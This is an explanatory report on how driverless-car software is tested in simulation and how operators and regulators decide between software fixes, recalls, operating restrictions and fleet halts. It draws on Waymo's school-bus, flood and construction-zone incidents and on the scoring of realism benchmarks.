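# Finding driverless-car failures in simulation, and deciding when to halt a fleet and investigate

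## How driverless cars are tested in simulation and taken off the road

In a driverless car, an automated driving system made up of sensors, computers and software does all the driving within set conditions, and nobody sits ready to take over. Most driverless cars are taxis. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, leads the American market, followed by Amazon's Zoox and Tesla. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached about 8,000 cars in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency count reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

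Developers do much of their testing in simulation because dangerous situations are rare on real roads and unsafe to stage there. In simulation, the driving software steers virtual cars through recorded or invented traffic. Some failures still happen on public roads, and the operator or a regulator then has to decide whether to keep the cars running while the software is repaired or to withdraw some or all of them.

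A system's operating domain, or "operational design domain", is the set of conditions in which it may drive by itself, including particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that Waymo judges readiness separately for each domain, so approval for residential streets with a 25-mile-an-hour limit may not carry over to an area with mixed speeds. When a fault occurs, or the car meets conditions outside its domain, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. That can mean parking on a side street or, after a total system failure, braking.

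### From sensor to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes each stage of the classical modular design, in which separate programs run in sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and the system compares the data with a detailed map to locate the car. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each moving object will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can inspect what passes from one stage to the next, which makes debugging easier and lets them replace one stage without rebuilding the others.

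Such a division helps engineers locate an error, as two collisions in Phoenix show. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers and the damage was minor. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Waymo could therefore trace the error to prediction. The second collision also showed that cars running the same software can repeat the same error.

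In an end-to-end system, a neural network turns camera images and other inputs into steering and acceleration, and training adjusts all of its parts together according to how well the car drives. Developers commonly train the network first to imitate human drivers, then refine it with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries manoeuvres, often in simulation, and receives rewards for safe and smooth ones. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recount. Such a network need not produce a list of objects before it outputs steering, so an engineer may have no intermediate output to check when the car errs.

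Many real systems fall between the two designs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because systems with that label often keep their internal structure but train it for the driving task. Waymo also places its own software between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned numerical codes and train together, but also output explicit objects and road features that other software can check. A separate onboard validation layer then tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends this design by arguing that pure end-to-end systems risk failures that are hard to understand. The argument has technical substance, but Waymo also competes with Tesla,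 which sells the end-to-end approach.

### One left turn through the testing cycle

At South Longmore Street and West Southern Avenue in Mesa, Arizona, a flashing yellow arrow lets cars turn left when there is a gap in oncoming traffic. Waymo's *How simulation turns one flashing yellow light into thousands of hours* (2017) describes how the company recreated this turn in simulation. A Waymo car recorded the scene with its sensors, and engineers then built a virtual copy of the junction with the same dimensions, lanes, kerbs and lights.

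The simplest way to use a recording is log replay, in which the driving software runs on the recorded drive while the other road users move as they did that day. Each time the engineers changed the software, they could test the new version on the same turn in identical conditions, and then at every other flashing yellow arrow that Waymo's cars had come across.

Engineers next make altered copies of the recorded drives, a process that Waymo calls fuzzing. They vary the speed of oncoming cars and the timing of the traffic lights, then add traffic that was never there, such as motorcycles riding between the lanes or joggers zigzagging across the street. Newer tools can change more of the scene. Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, is a generative neural network that produces the sensor data a car would receive, and an engineer can use it to change the weather or the hour of a recorded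 drive by typing an instruction. Developers also write some tests from scratch or base them on crash databases, so the tests include situations their own cars have not encountered.

Simulated runs are of little use without stated criteria for passing. Waymo keeps its criteria private, but the public benchmark nuPlan shows what they can look like. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) score each closed-loop run (one in which the software's choices move the simulated car) in two parts. The first part has four multipliers: causing no collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress. An outright failure on any of them makes the whole score zero. The second part is a weighted average, with a weight of 5 for keeping enough time before a possible collision, 5 for progress along the route, 4 for obeying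 the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A car that does everything else perfectly but earns nothing for obeying the speed limit scores 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Without the progress measures, a car that never moved would score very well.

Waymo tests its software in emergencies by comparing it with a simulated human driver. Webb and colleagues describe thousands of scenarios in which only immediate braking or steering avoids a crash, and a reference driver whose reaction time and braking are based on data from real motorists. The company also runs what it calls simulated deployments to estimate how often a software version would crash if it drove a given area without a human operator. One method runs the new version on old recordings, which is fast and covers many miles. The other puts the new version in a real car with a trained operator and simulates only what would have happened if the operator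 had not taken control. This method covers far fewer miles, but the software being tested actually drove most of them.

For a release, Waymo sets performance targets for each operating domain, with most weight on severe crashes. Its specialists then judge whether all the evidence together, rather than any single score, shows an "absence of unreasonable risk". Other developers seem to find this judgment just as hard. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, identifies deciding whether the evidence is sufficient as a more fundamental problem than producing more of it, and its participants reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria.

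California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary-sized vehicles and a structured written case for the system's safety, according to its announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted global rules in June 2026 that require virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria.

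After release, recordings of failures on the road can be used to test later versions of the software. Waymo's Critic program scans driverless trips and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better behaviour for those moments, trains the software on it, tests the new version in the simulator, and releases it once it has been approved through the company's safety process. Riders, employees and members of the public also report problems.

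### Open and closed loop

Suppose a recorded car travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour) braked to a stop, and the car behind stopped 5 metres short of its bumper. New software, running on the same recording, brakes just as hard but two seconds sooner, so the car should stop 30 metres further back.

In open-loop simulation, the early braking doesn't affect what happens next. The simulator scores the software's plan, which nuPlan does by measuring how close it is to the human driver's path. It then gives the software the next recorded moment, with the car where it was in the recording. The developer learns how far the software departs from the human driver, but not what would happen as a result.

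In closed-loop simulation, the braking changes the simulated car's position, and the software's next inputs depend on that new position. If the vehicle behind follows its recorded path, which ends 25 metres beyond the point where the simulated car is standing, it drives into the back of the simulated car. The simulator registers a crash that an attentive driver would probably have avoided. *NuPlan* (2021), the first paper on the benchmark, cites earlier work in which the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop runs arose because the other traffic could not react. Replay can also hide a failure, because a driver who happened to slow down in the recording will do so again, however rashly the tested car behaves.

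The usual remedy is to simulate drivers, cyclists or pedestrians that react to the car under test. In nuPlan, modelled drivers keep to the centre of their lane and set their speed with a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, so the car behind would slow down too. Karnchanachari and colleagues judged the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists too hard to model, so they left them on their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for end-to-end systems, deliberately replays recorded traffic in a closed loop, on the grounds that recorded movements are at least real, while reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic.

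Waymo and nuPlan use these terms differently. Waymo calls plain replay "open-loop" because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. The nuPlan terms are more exact. "Log replay" describes how the other road users move, and "open loop" or "closed loop" describes whether the tested car's choices affect what it encounters next.

### How much driving happens in simulation

Waymo's simulator became widely known in August 2017, when The Atlantic described a program that its engineers called Carcraft, after the game World of Warcraft. It began as a way to play back scenes from the road, according to the excerpt in Jalopnik's *Google Is Using A Virtual World To Test Self-Driving Cars Called 'Carcraft'*. Nextgov's *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* (2017), which carries the article's opening, describes a roundabout in Texas that a test car had failed to handle.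 The team built a copy of it at a test facility, digitised the driving there, and could then simulate thousands of variations of one manoeuvre. By Waymo's own figures, as many as 25,000 virtual cars were then driving up to 8 million miles a day, and the total for 2016 was more than 2.5 billion miles.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports that all the companies with California testing permits together drove a little over 9 million test miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025. By those older figures, Carcraft could simulate nearly that distance in a day. In February 2026, Waymo said it had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and "billions" of virtual miles.

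Waymo is the only source for its virtual mileage totals. California's mileage reports exclude simulation, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the February announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Simulated miles also vary in how much they test. Waymo favours difficult encounters over monotonous highway driving, so these encounters are more frequent in its virtual miles than on the road, but a very large total could still consist of near-copies of a few situations.

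### Four responses to a failure

An operator that discovers a dangerous flaw can update the software, file a recall, restrict where and when the cars drive, or halt the fleet. These responses often overlap.

A software update replaces the driving software on the cars. After the two Phoenix collisions, Waymo developed and tested a fix. It began updating its cars on December 20, 2023, nine days after the collisions, and had updated the entire fleet by January 12 without interrupting its ride service.

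In the United States, a recall is a legal filing in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and says how it will fix the defect. The procedure developed around privately owned cars, whose owners need to be told that a repair is due. Waymo owns its cars and can repair them before it files, so a recall need not take any car off the road. Waymo filed the recall for the Phoenix collisions in February 2024, about a month after the last car had received the new software. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with gates, chains and other obstacles. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025) cites a spokesperson as saying that the recall affected no vehicle then on the road, because all had the update.

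The same was true of a more serious defect, which led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 but had already repaired all of them by November 17, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined. The number of cars in a recall therefore counts those that ran the defective software, not those that stopped carrying passengers.

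An operating restriction withdraws the cars from part of their operating domain while the rest of the service runs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. It had no finished remedy. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations as a stopgap and updated the maps in all affected cars by April 20, 2026, then filed the recall on May 6. Regulators can impose restrictions too. California's 2026 rules allow limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. In November 2026, the state barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

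A fleet halt takes all of an operator's driverless cars off the road. When a car parks itself after a fault, the danger from that car is removed, but all the others may have the same fault, and a halt deals with that possibility. According to Webb and colleagues, Waymo keeps engineers on call day and night who can stop all or part of the fleet. A halt ends the public's exposure for as long as it lasts, but it also cuts off the driverless recordings that feed the testing cycle. Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation or driving with test operators can replace those recordings. The company has an interest in that view because it supports keeping the cars in service.

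## The main views on simulation and on halting a fleet

People disagree about what a good result in a simulator proves, but hardly anyone in this dispute wants developers to stop simulating. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry, accepts that cars need simulation to learn to drive, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The disagreement about simulator results carries over to halting a fleet, because an operator whose driverless cars are off the road has to rely mainly on simulation and drives with a person at the wheel to show that a repair works.

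### Events that no fleet could record

Waymo says some dangerous events are so rare that a fleet may drive 200 million miles without recording one. It says most simulators in the industry also lack these events, because developers train them only on recordings from their own cars. Waymo's world model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. The company expects this broader training to let its model simulate situations its cars have never observed, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

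Engineers can use simulation to test whether a car that gave way on a recorded drive could safely have gone first, which a road test can't do because it can't recreate the same moment. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a drive with simulated camera and lidar data, so they are no longer limited to places where a Waymo car has been.

For this purpose, invented scenes don't have to occur at their real-world frequency. If the simulated car drives into a flooded cul-de-sac, the engineers have found a weakness to repair, even if such floods are rare. But the scene has to be realistic enough, or the engineers may repair a fault that exists only in the simulator and miss one that exists on the road. Raquel Urtasun, the founder of Waabi, another developer, concedes this point. She told Axios that developers should have to prove their simulators are realistic before any regulator uses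 simulated driving tests to approve cars.

### Measuring how often a car would crash

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University want simulation to estimate how many crashes per mile a car would have in ordinary traffic, as well as to supply difficult scenes. They want an independent tester to produce that estimate.

Liu, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that a list of scenarios a car once passed doesn't establish how safe it is. Driving software that relies on learned networks may behave differently when it encounters the same scene again, and an outsider can't predict its failures from its design, so the tester needs a probability of failure. But serious events are so rare on real roads that measuring their rate could take hundreds of millions of miles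 or more, and simulating that distance in ordinary traffic would also be impractical.

They propose two tests. One resembles a driving-licence exam, in which the car has to show basic skills such as turning left across traffic or responding to a pedestrian. The other puts the car on whole trips through simulated traffic, where the modelled drivers make mistakes and crash about as often as real ones do. To save time, the tester makes those drivers behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, then corrects for this when counting crashes. If a dangerous cut-in happens a thousand times too often, each crash that follows from one counts as a thousandth of a crash. This gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in far fewer simulated miles.

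"Unbiased" here means only that, on average, the shortcut gives the same crash rate as a very long run in the ordinary simulated traffic. If that traffic differs from real traffic, the tester gets a crash rate that is accurate for the simulation but not for real roads. Liu and Feng therefore put great weight on statistical fidelity, which means their simulated drivers must reproduce how often each kind of crash happens as well as how traffic looks.

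Their approach is also attractive because the dangerous drivers respond to the particular car under test, so they can lead it into failures that nobody wrote into a test plan. This directly answers people who think simulators only return what their builders put in.

### What the builders left out

Koopman doubts that any such answer can be complete. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) assume a perfect simulator for the sake of argument, and point out that someone still has to decide which events to run in it. Simulation lets developers test a known rare event without waiting for it to happen on the road, but it doesn't reveal which rare events exist. Finding those takes as many miles of road observation as it would without simulation, although Koopman and his colleagues acknowledge that ordinary cars with human drivers can collect a large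 share of those miles.

Repairs bring a further difficulty, known in software testing as the "pesticide paradox". If a developer keeps running the same tests and fixing the failures until everything passes, the software is free of the bugs those tests can find. It may still contain bugs that appear in slightly different situations, much as the insects that survive a pesticide are the ones it can't kill.

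The builders may also categorise the world differently from the network they are testing. In *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black imagine a test plan for a child at a painted crossing. The testers vary the child's size, the weather and the clutter in the scene, and believe they have covered the situation. But the network has picked up an accidental pattern in its training data and uses shirt colour to predict who will step into the street. The testers never vary shirt colour systematically, because no human driver would think it mattered. This hypothetical example illustrates how a plan can look complete to its makers but leave part of the system untested.

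Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, puts the objection more harshly. She told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate these systems was "the ultimate in hubris" and would lead to deaths. Her concern is that the process is circular. For example, if a world model gets the look of floodwater wrong, a car trained on its images learns the error, and a test that uses the same model can't expose it.

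Waymo answered by citing its safety record, which it said included ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that record is sound, it is evidence for Waymo's whole process, including its road testing, onboard checks and remote staff, but it can't show how much the simulator contributed.

Developers have a reply to Koopman's objection that they can simulate only what they thought of. A model with broad knowledge of the world may add details to a scene that no engineer specified, and Liu and Feng's simulated dangerous drivers find failures without a script. But an engineer still has to request a scene such as a tornado. In their published test, Liu and colleagues limited the car to city streets with a 30-mile-an-hour speed limit, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather. Their traffic may behave in many unexpected ways, but the test won't include a flooded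 road at night. A better test of Koopman's objection than listing unforeseen hazards is whether the failures that later happen on the road belong to kinds that developers had already simulated, since a hazard on the list is no longer unforeseen.

### Stopping until the cause is found

After Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told ABC News that the cars "don't need to be operating on our roadways" until Waymo fixed the problem, Good Morning America reported.

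The police can deal with one human driver who passes a stopped school bus, but Waymo's cars share their software, so if one does it, any of the others may too. Until someone finds the cause, nobody knows which other situations will trigger the fault, so anyone who keeps part of the service running is guessing that it is safe.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, Koopman counts three problems that quick fixes failed to solve: passing school buses, entering flooded roads, and driving through closed construction areas. Each time, Waymo said it had dealt with the problem and kept operating, and more incidents followed. In the construction-zone case, the first event came on April 11 and five more on April 19. Koopman thinks a company that put safety first would have started an urgent review and stand-down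 after the first event. He doesn't specify how much of the fleet the stand-down should cover.

He also asks why Waymo didn't treat the quick fixes as recalls from the start, and how many others it has made that the public hasn't heard about. The case for stopping therefore rests partly on distrust of an operator that judges its own repairs and loses money every day its cars stand idle.

Some critics want more than a temporary halt. The California Teamsters, a labour union, want the state to revoke Waymo's operating licence, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. The union represents people who drive for a living, so it has an interest in the outcome apart from safety.

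### Withdrawing only from the dangerous conditions

California's freeway ban of November 2026 was narrower because the state was specifically concerned that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the Department of Motor Vehicles describing these as zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

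The reasoning is that a fault endangers people only in certain conditions. A car that misreads a closed freeway lane at speed can kill a road worker, but the same car may handle a residential street well. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. Halting them all would remove a useful and perhaps safe service to prevent a danger that arises elsewhere. The company can keep testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so a restriction need not stop work on the repair.

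The Austin school district used similar reasoning in its formal demand, despite Pickford's broader remark. Its letter, in NHTSA's investigation file, asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. That would have kept the cars away from school buses and still let them run nearly 16 hours a day.

Koopman replies that such restrictions are hard to carry out because the real world keeps changing in ways an operator can't track. Waymo's experience in spring 2026 partly supports him. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the April incidents, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones.

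The failure most weakens the case for narrow restrictions. To stay out of construction zones, a car or its operator has to know where they are, and that ability was in doubt. Staying off freeways altogether takes only a map, so this wider restriction is much easier to enforce, but it still assumes that the fault affects only freeway driving. Waymo's description of the defect included giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and a similar tendency might cause a different kind of failure on city streets.

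### Driving on while engineers repair the fault

Waymo refused to suspend service around Austin's schools. The school district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, says in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". According to Axios, Waymo believed its November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district reported five more incidents in November and said they came after Waymo's software updates.

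The general argument for keeping a robotaxi fleet running is that people still need to travel when the service stops. Many will go in cars with human drivers, and if those drivers crash more often, the halt will cause injuries, though nobody will ever identify which people were hurt because of it.

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gives the best-known version of this argument. Kalra and Groves compared letting the public buy automated cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They modeled future road deaths under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve, and how much people would drive.

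RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of the miles driven 40 years after their introduction, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. Buyers adopt these faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

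In this model, early introduction replaces human drivers with somewhat safer cars sooner, and the cars improve faster because they learn from the miles they drive. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compared the cars to new human drivers, who are allowed on the road with modest skills because they need practice to improve. Among the conditions they tried, Kalra and Groves found none in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term. At best, waiting led to about as many deaths as early introduction, and that required the cars to improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

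That condition links the argument about halts to the argument about simulation. If a simulator can supply most of the experience a car needs, the car can keep improving quickly while it is off the road, so a halt delays its progress much less. A developer who makes large claims for simulation therefore weakens one of the reasons for keeping a faulty fleet in service. The other reason, that human drivers would take over the trips, doesn't depend on the simulator.

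Kalra and Groves studied the date of introduction, so their figures don't show how a two-week halt over a known defect would affect safety. Waymo's safety claims allow a rough estimate. As Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company claims 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. If human drivers took over every mile during a halt, the halt would make people safer only if the defect would have added more than 82 injury crashes over that distance.

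The case for keeping the fleet running draws much of its strength from this demanding threshold, but the threshold rests on assumptions that favour the operator. If the fleet were halted, some passengers would walk, take a train or stay at home. The 82 percent is an average over all of Waymo's driving, so it may not hold on a freeway with a lane closed for construction. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by earlier versions may not show how the current one performs.

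Koopman rejects judging robotaxis by whether they save lives overall. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he argued that this will take years to learn, and that until then people will compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time. He conceded that judging incident by incident may not be the best policy on utilitarian grounds, but he expects society to insist on it anyway, particularly when a car endangers schoolchildren.

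RAND's researchers take public reaction seriously too. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than anything else, and she thought the right standard probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Her warning could also be used to defend a prompt halt, to keep public trust. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, an earlier RAND commentary (2016), noted that manufacturers who only have to beat the average driver may have no reason to do better. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle company, when the study appeared. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.

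Operators use different policies for different faults. After the California order, Waymo filed two recalls on the same day, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Because cars had entered closed freeway lanes, it suspended freeway trips until it was confident of a solution. Cars could also fail to retain a police officer's hand signal once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had been sending out a software update for that fault since mid-September, while its taxi service continued.

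### What a car must show before it returns

After any full or partial halt, someone has to decide when the cars can return. One standard for that decision is how the cars behave. California's DMV, for example, will review Waymo's freeway ban once the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has not publicly asked Waymo to explain what went on inside the software.

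Research by Liu and colleagues provides the theoretical support for this standard. They treat the car as a black box and judge it by its behavior, as an examiner judges a learner driver. A sufficiently varied test should expose a bad repair whether or not anyone understands the original fault. Requiring an internal explanation could also keep a safe car off the road indefinitely if its network is too complicated for anyone to explain.

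Others think passing tests is too weak a standard after a failure, because the car had presumably passed its tests before it failed. Repeating the same tests finds fewer and fewer new faults, which is known as the pesticide paradox, so an engineer who reruns the failed scene until the car handles it has shown little about the next scene. If she knows what caused the failure, she can work out where else the same cause would produce failures and test there.

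Waymo's construction-zone recall illustrates the problem. In May 2026, its safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company could identify and address the "root causes". In the July version of the recall report, the field for the cause is blank. The description of the defect offers two explanations joined by "and/or": the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they prioritised avoiding other hazards. These would be different faults, because in the second case the car may have recognised that the lane was closed and entered it anyway. The company may well know more than it published. Its remedy addressed both faults, but in November its cars entered construction zones again.

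More school-bus incidents followed in January 2026, after Waymo's recall. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, separately set out to determine their probable cause and recommend ways to prevent them.

Koopman, Kane and Black warn, however, that people who explain why a car failed are subject to the same bias as people who design its tests. They may blame rain or poor light, because those would trouble a human driver, when the network was responding to something else. A wrong explanation could do more harm than no explanation if a regulator relies on it to let the cars return to the road.

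Absolute proof is impossible under either standard. The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop during school-bus hours until it could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law, which no finite set of tests can do. Driving enough miles to prove safety before deployment would take decades or longer, according to earlier research that RAND cites in *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). For rare failures, most of the evidence for a restart therefore has to come from simulation, so Koopman's doubts about simulation are also reasons to doubt that a restart is safe.

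### What would decide between these views

Waymo's claims for its simulator depend on whether a simulated street behaves like a real one. Liu and Feng's method depends on this too, but it must also find rare crashes and estimate correctly how often they happen. Testing Koopman's objection requires checking the record on public roads to see whether cars that did well in simulation went on to drive safely, and whether their failures were of kinds that the simulators lacked.

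Past cases show which failures have led to halts and who had the power to order them. It is harder to decide how many failures should trigger a halt and how much of the service should stop. That depends on how serious each failure is, how likely it is to recur, and how much harm human drivers would do while the cars are off the road.

Waiting to learn the cause of a failure makes sense only if investigators can find it. They can replay the recordings and rerun the event in simulation, changing one thing at a time. If several explanations remain, researchers may have to look inside the driving network to see what it registered when it made the mistake. It is uncertain whether their methods can identify the cause.

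## Whether a simulated street behaves like the real one

In log replay, the traffic and sensor data come from a real street. Developers can replace parts of the recording with models of the other drivers or of what the cameras and lidar would pick up, or replace all of it with a world model. Each replacement lets them test situations that the recording can't cover but may also introduce errors.

### Where a recording stops being valid

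Because replayed traffic can't react, even a slight change in speed can end in a false collision. Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 15 metres a second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. When new software is tested on this recording, it slows to 13 metres a second because a pedestrian is standing near the kerb. The car behind keeps its recorded speed, so it gains 2 metres every second and hits the tested car after ten seconds.

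The false collision happens after a time equal to the initial gap divided by the difference in speed, but the run becomes unrealistic sooner. After five seconds the gap is 10 metres, which a car at 15 metres a second covers in two-thirds of a second. By then, software that tracks the traffic behind it is responding to tailgating that didn't happen on the real street.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues at Waymo call this drift "pose divergence" in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). They warn that replayed traffic never gives way, which makes real drivers look far more aggressive than they are. Simulated drivers that follow simple rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model in nuPlan, by contrast accommodate almost anything, so software that forces its way into a lane might pass every test against them.

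A car running new software strays from the recording when the software makes a different decision. If an engineer discards every run in which the car strays too far, she loses the runs most useful for evaluating the change.

### Simulated drivers that learn from recordings

Researchers want simulated drivers to give way about as often as people do, so they train them on recorded traffic. Waymo's public motion dataset has about 487,000 training scenes, each with roughly one second of past movement and the eight seconds that followed. A neural network receives the map and the past movement and predicts what each car, cyclist and pedestrian will do next. Training raises the probability the network assigns to what they actually did. Many current networks choose from a fixed set of short movements, much as a language model chooses the next word.

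When a motion-prediction network drives a simulated car, its predictions become its next input. A slightly wide turn puts the car somewhere the recorded driver never was, the next prediction is a little worse, and the errors build up. Montali and colleagues tested a network this way. It scored 0.575 for realism when it made a new plan twice a second, but 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second and so worked from its own output more often. The winning entry in their 2023 competition was the only one that benefited from closed-loop training, in which a network can learn to recover from its own errors.

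Some newer models add reinforcement learning. *RLFTSim* (2026) describes one that first learns to imitate recorded traffic and is then trained further in simulation, with a reward derived from the competition's realism score. Any flaw in the score can therefore distort how the simulated drivers behave.

Teams in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge take about one second of a recorded scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 road users. The recording shows only one of the many ways the traffic could have gone, so the organisers estimate how probable the real movement was, given the 32 simulated futures.

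For speed, the scoring program sorts each road user's speeds from all 32 simulated futures into a histogram. It finds the share of simulated speeds that fall in the same bin as the real speed at each moment, then takes the geometric mean of those shares. If a real car's speed stays in a bin that holds a quarter of the simulated speeds, the score is 0.25.

The program ignores when each speed occurred during the eight seconds, so even a perfect copy loses points. If a car waited for four seconds and then moved at one steady speed for four, the simulator could score at most 0.5 for that car's speed, because each of the two speeds makes up half of the histogram.

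Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge page lists ten measures. They cover speed and acceleration, distance from other road users, collisions, and whether a vehicle stays on the road and stops at red lights. The final score is a weighted average of the ten.

In 2023 the best entry scored 0.645. A driver that just keeps its last speed and direction scored 0.287, and an exact copy of the recording scored 0.722. Waymo has since changed the measures, so later scores are on a different scale. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator that uses hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 scale.

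Waymo held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges*. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) includes a July 2026 ranking in which the model SMART-R1 leads with 0.7855. The trivial driver scores 0.3985 and the exact copy scores 0.8330, so SMART-R1 has closed about 89 percent of the gap between them.

The RLFTSim paper gives the model a slightly higher score of 0.7867, but that figure assumes every model in the comparison handles traffic lights perfectly. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SMART-R1, lists RLFTSim's score on the official 2025 leaderboard as 0.7844. Such small differences may be statistically real, but they are unlikely to change how a car tested among these models is judged.

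### What a high realism score leaves open

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Daphne Cornelisse tested the score on altered recordings. Collisions and departures from the road make up half of the score, and the program counts only whether a road user collides in a given future, not how often. Adding one collision to each of the 32 futures lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single future barely changed it.

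She also checked 5,000 recorded scenes and found that 4.2 percent of the paths contained a collision and 16.3 percent left the road. The dataset records normal driving, so she attributes almost all the collisions to labelling errors. A simulated driver that copied the recorded people exactly, but never collided or left the road, scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

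People want robotaxis that never make mistakes, but a simulated street needs some drivers who do, because real streets have distracted drivers. Montali and colleagues make this point about competition entrants who discarded every simulated future that contained a collision. Deleting the crashes can make the car under test look safer than it is. Labelling errors are harmful whether a model is trained as a robotaxi or as a simulated driver, because learning to drive over a wrongly drawn kerb doesn't make its driving more like a person's.

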